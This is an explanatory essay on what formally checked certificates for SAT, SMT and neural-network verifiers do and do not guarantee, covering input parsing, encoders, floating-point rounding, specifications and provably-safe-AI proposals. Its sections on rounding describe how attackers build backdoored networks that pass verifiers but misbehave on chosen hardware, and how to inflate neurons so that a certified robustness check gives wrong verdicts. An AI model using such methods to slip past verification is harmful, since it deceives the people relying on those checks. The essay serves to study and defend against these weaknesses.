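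In another review, the reviewer inserted 18 errors into the program that reads bit-vector and floating-point queries. The agents' original tests missed 15 of them, including three that could have let a false claim pass. One of those three confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which now catch all 18 errors. Philipp also found and fixed weaknesses in the tools that supervise the agents' work.

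Philipp is the only author, and all the agents used models from one family, so a reviewing agent may overlook the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. This matters less for the proofs, which Isabelle and Verus check, than for the specifications and the programs that read the input, which they don't.

The perfect score on z3 queries also doesn't show how the system would do on other people's code. Nine of the 20 Rust packages came from Philipp's tutorial on Verus. An agent wrote eight others to explore Verus's features before the certificate format was designed, and the last three are the checkers themselves. The SMT checkers don't support strings or the theory of arrays, so a query that uses either one counts as not certified. The answer-set problems weren't an independent test either, because the agents had used the same collection to decide whether each new version of the proof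 format was ready.

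## What can still be false after a certificate has passed?

A checked certificate shows that one formula has no solution. People usually want to answer a question about a program, a mathematical problem or a machine. For the certificate to answer it, the checker must have read the right formula, and that formula must express the question correctly. If the question is about a machine, the formula must also describe how the machine behaves, and the proved property must be the one people need. Any of these conditions can fail even if every step of the proof is valid.

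### Reading the input

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a new SMT solver for program verification as a simpler alternative to z3 and cvc5, with about 13,600 lines of code instead of several hundred thousand. The solver, also called Sundance, writes a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer, in a variant of the eDRAT format. Shah and colleagues ran it on 21,531 queries and checked the resulting proofs with an extended version of Valido. All the checks succeeded except one, which ran out of time.

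Philipp found that Sundance can nevertheless prove the wrong thing. A short query about a whole number x is enough:

1. The command `push` opens a temporary section.
2. The query asserts that x = 1.
3. The command `pop` closes the section and discards everything asserted in it.
4. The query asserts that x = 2 and asks for a solution.

Only x = 2 remains, so the query has a solution. But Sundance ignored both commands, kept both assertions and answered "unsatisfiable". Its proof correctly shows that x can't be both 1 and 2, and Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted it.

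An eDRAT proof starts from the clauses that the solver made from the input, so a check that relies on those clauses can't detect a mistake in making them.

Philipp's own SMT checkers avoid this by reading the query themselves, including its `push` and `pop` commands. They accept an assumption only if the query asserts it and hasn't discarded it. If a certificate relies on any other assumption, they report only that the listed assumptions contradict each other, and the query doesn't count as certified. Proof-carrying code has the same safeguard, since the receiver uses the code it received to compute the statement that must be proved.

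Even a careful reader may not know what a neural network verifier's input means. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX, the usual file format for networks, has a formally defined meaning. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in one sentence, and only as taking an input and a filter and computing the output. Two programs could therefore interpret the same file differently without either violating the standard.

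### Translating a problem into a formula

To use a SAT solver on a mathematical problem, someone first has to write an encoder, a program that translates the problem into clauses. If the encoder adds a clause that is too strict, the formula may exclude real solutions, and the solver can then correctly prove it unsatisfiable although the problem has a solution. A missing clause is less dangerous. It may create false solutions, but if the weaker formula has no solution, neither does the problem.

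Queen domination shows how much depends on the encoding. The problem is to place as few queens as possible on a chessboard so that they occupy or attack every square. On a 4 × 4 board two queens are enough, and there are 12 ways to place them, or three if rotations and reflections count as the same.

For the 16 × 16 board, the published number of different solutions was 43. Rostami and Bright (2025), in *Queen Domination by SAT Solving*, found 371. The old number came from a specialised search program, Unidom, not from a SAT encoding. Rostami and Bright discovered that Unidom misses solutions when run with certain settings, but they don't know whether that caused the wrong count.

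The encoding has a variable for every square, which is true if a queen stands there, and one for every row, column and diagonal. The main clauses require that every line whose variable is true contains a queen and that every square lies on at least one such line. Further constraints limit the number of queens and exclude rotated and reflected copies. Each time the solver finds a solution, it adds a clause that rules out that solution and continues. When the formula becomes unsatisfiable, the certificate shows that no solutions are left.

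Anyone can confirm that there are at least 371 solutions by checking the placements one by one, so the number 43 is wrong even if the new encoding has a mistake. But the claim that there are no more than 371 depends on the encoding. If the encoder had left one diagonal out of the clause for some square, the formula would reject every placement that attacks this square only along that diagonal. The count would be too low, and the certificate would still pass.

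The certificates also contain clauses that rule out known solutions. These clauses don't follow from the formula, so Rostami and Bright's checker, a modified version of drat-trim, accepts them without proof.

Program verifiers contain encoders too. Philipp lists three known bugs in the version of Verus used in that project. Each lets Verus accept a false claim about an ordinary program. In one, Verus treats two different bit-shift expressions as equal. Verus makes the mistake before it writes the query, so z3's "unsatisfiable" answer is correct and its certificate passes.

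### Encoders with a correctness proof

The remedy is to prove the encoder correct, preferably in the same proof assistant that checks the certificate. *PBLean* describes the three parts this requires:

- a function that translates any instance of the problem into constraints
- a proof that if the constraints are unsatisfiable, the instance has no solution
- a theorem that combines this proof with the checked certificate

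One of its examples concerns independent sets, which are sets of points in a graph with no two joined by a line. To check whether a graph has an independent set of at least k points, the encoder gives each point a variable that is 1 if the point is in the set. For every line between points u and v, it adds the constraint (1 − u) + (1 − v) ≥ 1, so at least one of the two is not in the set. It also requires the variables to sum to at least k.

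The correctness proof is short. If such a set exists, giving its points the value 1 and all others the value 0 satisfies every constraint. So if the constraints have no solution, no such set exists. If the encoder added a constraint that was too strict, this argument would fail and Lean would reject the proof. In the largest test, the complete check took 200 seconds for a graph with 101 points and 2,525 lines.

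Szeider used the same method for the five theorems imported with lrat-catcher, but the connection between the formula and the theorem varies. For the Ramsey number R(4,4) and the two van der Waerden numbers, the Lean theorems refer directly to the encoder's output.

For queen domination, the solver worked on a file that lacked some clauses that are always true. Lean therefore checks that every clause in the file either comes from the encoder or rules out one of the listed solutions. This is enough, because adding clauses to an unsatisfiable formula can't make it satisfiable. The final theorem for the 19 × 19 board is that every set of at most ten queens that covers the board is a rotation or reflection of one of 11 listed placements. Szeider also proved the corresponding theorem for the 16 × 16 board, which confirms the 371 solutions without relying on any unproved clauses from the solver.

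The fifth theorem states that a graph from Keller's conjecture, which is about filling space with cubes, has no set of 128 points that are all joined to each other. The encoder uses symmetry breaking, and the proof that this doesn't lose any solutions took around 2,000 lines of Lean. Szeider did not formalise the step from this graph to the cubes, although a proof of it exists in an older version of Lean.

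These proofs can take longer to write than the encoder. According to *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, experienced Lean users needed about 300 hours over three months to formalise the hexagon theorem. About a third of their 4,700 lines deals with the encoding and symmetry breaking, and another 40% develops the geometry that the proof needs.

In *End-to-End Verification for Subgraph Solving* (2024), Gocht, McCreesh and colleagues built verified encoders into a stand-alone program for several graph problems, such as finding one graph inside another or finding the largest group of points all joined to each other. They verified the encoders together with the pseudo-Boolean checker CakePB in CakeML, so the program's verdict is about the graphs, not just the inequalities that encode the problem. As with cake_lpr, users get a verdict instead of a theorem but don't have to trust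 a compiler.

A verified encoder can also help find mistakes in other programs. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) presents one for planning problems, where the task is to find a series of actions that leads to a goal. Comparing it with Madagascar, an existing planner that uses a SAT solver, revealed a bug in Madagascar.

Sometimes the encoding depends on mathematics that nobody has formalised. A projective plane of order ten would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which any two points share exactly one line. Two large computer searches concluded that none exists, but Rostami and Bright report that researchers later found errors in the intermediate results of both. *A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten* (2019) gives a certificate for one case of the problem. The paper explicitly avoids calling it a formal proof, because the step from the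 plane to the formula uses theorems without machine-checked proofs.

A verified encoder prevents errors in the encoding from producing a false theorem, but someone still has to read the theorem's statement and decide whether it expresses what they meant. The statement is a few lines long for the queens problem, but it can be much longer for a network or a program.

### Networks that round their results

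Marabou's certificates represent a neural network as exact equations between real numbers. A deployed network nearly always uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation, so it computes a slightly different function. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap.

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example with the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. The usual double-precision format has 53 binary digits, which is one too few to represent 2⁵³ + 1. If the computer rounds this number down to 2⁵³, the two orders give different results:

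- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Verifiers often can't determine the order in which a network will carry out its arithmetic operations. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, ONNX files don't specify it. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order from run to run, and some software automatically chooses between several algorithms for the same layer or merges layers to save time.

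Using exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the check more reliable for the exact network, not for the deployed one. Careful rounding in the verifier isn't enough either. Many verifiers calculate a lower and an upper bound for each value and round them outwards to be safe. If the verifier adds in the second order above, no rounding occurs, so both bounds are 1. A computer that adds in the first order gets 0, which is outside these bounds.

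Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that differences between the exact and floating-point versions of a network can invalidate a verifier's results. Their algorithm, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, searches for inputs on which the floating-point version violates a property that a verifier has proved for the exact version. Szász and colleagues note that the method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.

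Their own attack doesn't have this limitation. They build networks with backdoors that respond to the computer instead of the input. A sum like the one above, which gives 1 in one order and 0 in the other, could switch a hidden part of the network on or off. The network then behaves well in the verifier's calculations, but on the attacker's chosen hardware it can, for example, misclassify most inputs. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attacker has to supply the network and know enough about how it will run, so this matters mainly to people who use other people's networks.

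### Allowing for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for another kind of verifier. It uses a number L, the Lipschitz constant, that limits how quickly a network's outputs can change. Suppose the winning class leads another class by a margin m, and the input may move by a distance of at most ε. The lead can shrink by at most L · ε, so the answer can't switch to that class if

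m > L · ε.

With L = 5 and ε = 0.3, for example, a lead of 3 is safe because it can shrink by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. An existing program does this test in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked correctness proof. The program usually overestimates L, which might leave enough margin to cover rounding errors.

The program can declare an input safe even though the deployed network gives a nearby input a different class. Murray searched for such pairs on three image classifiers and found them easily. The two inputs in each pair were at most about two millionths apart. At the distances people normally use, a search around the ordinary test images found no wrong verdicts.

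Murray then acted as an attacker who controls the network, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost completely cancel, and L stays the same. But in floating-point arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction.

The changed network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verified program declared 9,549 of the 10,000 images safe, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. For the other two classifiers, where Murray added three and four million instead of one million, he found 204 and 370 wrong verdicts, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the images declared safe. The real numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

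Murray's solution is to calculate separately how much rounding could change the outputs for any input within the distance ε. If D is the resulting bound for the lead, the test becomes, roughly,

m > L · ε + D.

The new program must also ensure that no number becomes too large for the format. It rejected every verdict that Murray had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. The stricter test made little difference to the share of inputs that were both correctly classified and declared safe, except on one network for colour photographs. For that network, more precise measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss.

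The theory behind this test has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but the program is unverified Python code. The proof assumes that the hardware rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can represent. It covers ReLU and similar functions, but not curved ones such as the sigmoid. In principle, the proof doesn't have to assume a particular order of addition, since the textbook bound on the rounding error of a sum is the same for every order.

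Another option is to avoid floating-point numbers. Some networks use small whole numbers instead, which give the same sum in any order. Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers already verify such networks with bit-vector formulas, and some even simpler networks with SAT formulas. If the encoding is right, a SAT solver's certificate would then apply to the same arithmetic that the deployed network uses.

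### Is it the right property?

Many neural network proofs establish robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Each proof covers a small region around one chosen input. If the network misclassifies that input, it can still be robust and give the same wrong answer everywhere in the region.

Most inputs that a network receives in use also lie outside these regions. Ideally, a specification would cover every realistic input, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nobody has precisely defined, say, all realistic photographs of a road. The usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training images. Such specifications are also hard to review, since the robustness property for one image of a handwritten digit takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

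A property of the network may be only part of what matters. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, explains this with two cars. A neural network controls the rear car, and the goal is to avoid a collision. If the gap closes at speed v and the rear car can slow down by B every second, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to match the front car's speed. A proof that the cars never collide then has three parts:

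1. Whenever the distance is greater than v²/(2B), the network brakes at rate B or harder.
2. This remains true when the program converts sensor readings into the network's inputs and its outputs into commands.
3. Any controller that behaves this way prevents a collision.

A neural network verifier can certify only the first part. The third part is about the motion of cars, needs a different kind of prover, and assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed.

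Suppose the front car drives at 20 metres per second and the rear car at 30, with 12 metres between them. If the rear car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres of the gap to match the front car's speed, so the theorem applies. But if the front car also brakes at that rate, the gap keeps closing at 10 metres per second and the cars collide after 1.2 seconds, even though all three proofs are still valid.

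Software specifications also have gaps. Philipp's theorem about the LRAT checkers states that they never accept a false certificate. A checker would still satisfy this theorem if it had a backdoor that made it reject certain valid certificates, or if it secretly copied its input to somebody else. Philipp points out that only a person reviewing the specification could notice that it allows such a checker.

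### Proposals to require proofs of AI safety

Some researchers want developers to prove that advanced AI systems are safe before running them. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), extending the idea of proof-carrying code. Under their proposal, hardware would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met the required rules. AI systems could write both the program and the proof, and nobody would have to trust those systems.

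In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed a more general framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model.

The main objection is that this moves the risk into the world model and the specification, which no checker can confirm. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it can at best cover a rough approximation of what an AI system does in the physical world. The world model in the car example left out the front car's brakes, and a model of how an AI system might affect people would leave out far more.

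Dalrymple and colleagues accept that no world model will be complete, but they think a model can allow for uncertainty. In the car example, the model could let the front car brake at any rate up to a realistic maximum, and the proof would have to cover all these cases. After deployment, a monitor could compare the model with what happens and switch the system to a simpler, safer mode if the two differ. They also argue that people can inspect and criticise an explicit model, whereas the assumptions inside a trained network are hidden.

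This reply is convincing when people can list what might go wrong, as with brakes, which have physical limits, or a program, whose possible effects on memory are well defined. The reply is much weaker for a general-purpose AI system that advises millions of people, because nobody knows how to write down what counts as harmful advice or how people will act on it. The networks in such systems are also far too large for current methods for producing certificates.

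Philipp's project supports Tegmark and Omohundro on one point, because AI agents wrote every proof and verified checker in it. But a person still had to review the specifications, which run to about 2,500 lines in Isabelle and about the same number in the copies for Verus. Philipp considers the specifications the main remaining risk, even though they describe only solver formats and simple logics.

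### Certificates and probability estimates

A developer could instead train a model to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. This doesn't require a formal world model or a specification, so the developer can apply it to questions that nobody knows how to formalise. But an outsider can check much less of the result.

Suppose the model gives an action a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. There are no steps to check, and one outcome can hardly confirm the number. An outsider can only test the model's record by collecting many actions with the same estimate and counting how many caused harm. Even if none did, it would take about 30,000 independent cases to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. The record also doesn't cover new kinds of action or an attacker who searches for cases the model gets wrong.

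With a certificate, an outsider can check the whole argument for a single case without relying on a track record. The result covers every input in the stated region, including any that an attacker might choose. The outsider can also read the assumptions and object to them, such as the assumption that the front car drives at a constant speed.

A proof can also be about a probability. For example, given a mathematical model of how often the front car brakes, a verifier could prove an upper bound on the chance of a collision. Komendantskaya writes that verifiers that give such probabilistic guarantees are starting to appear but don't yet produce certificates, and that producing them would require proof assistants with extensive libraries of probability theory. A certificate would let outsiders check the calculation, but the assumed braking frequency would still have to come from data about real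 traffic.
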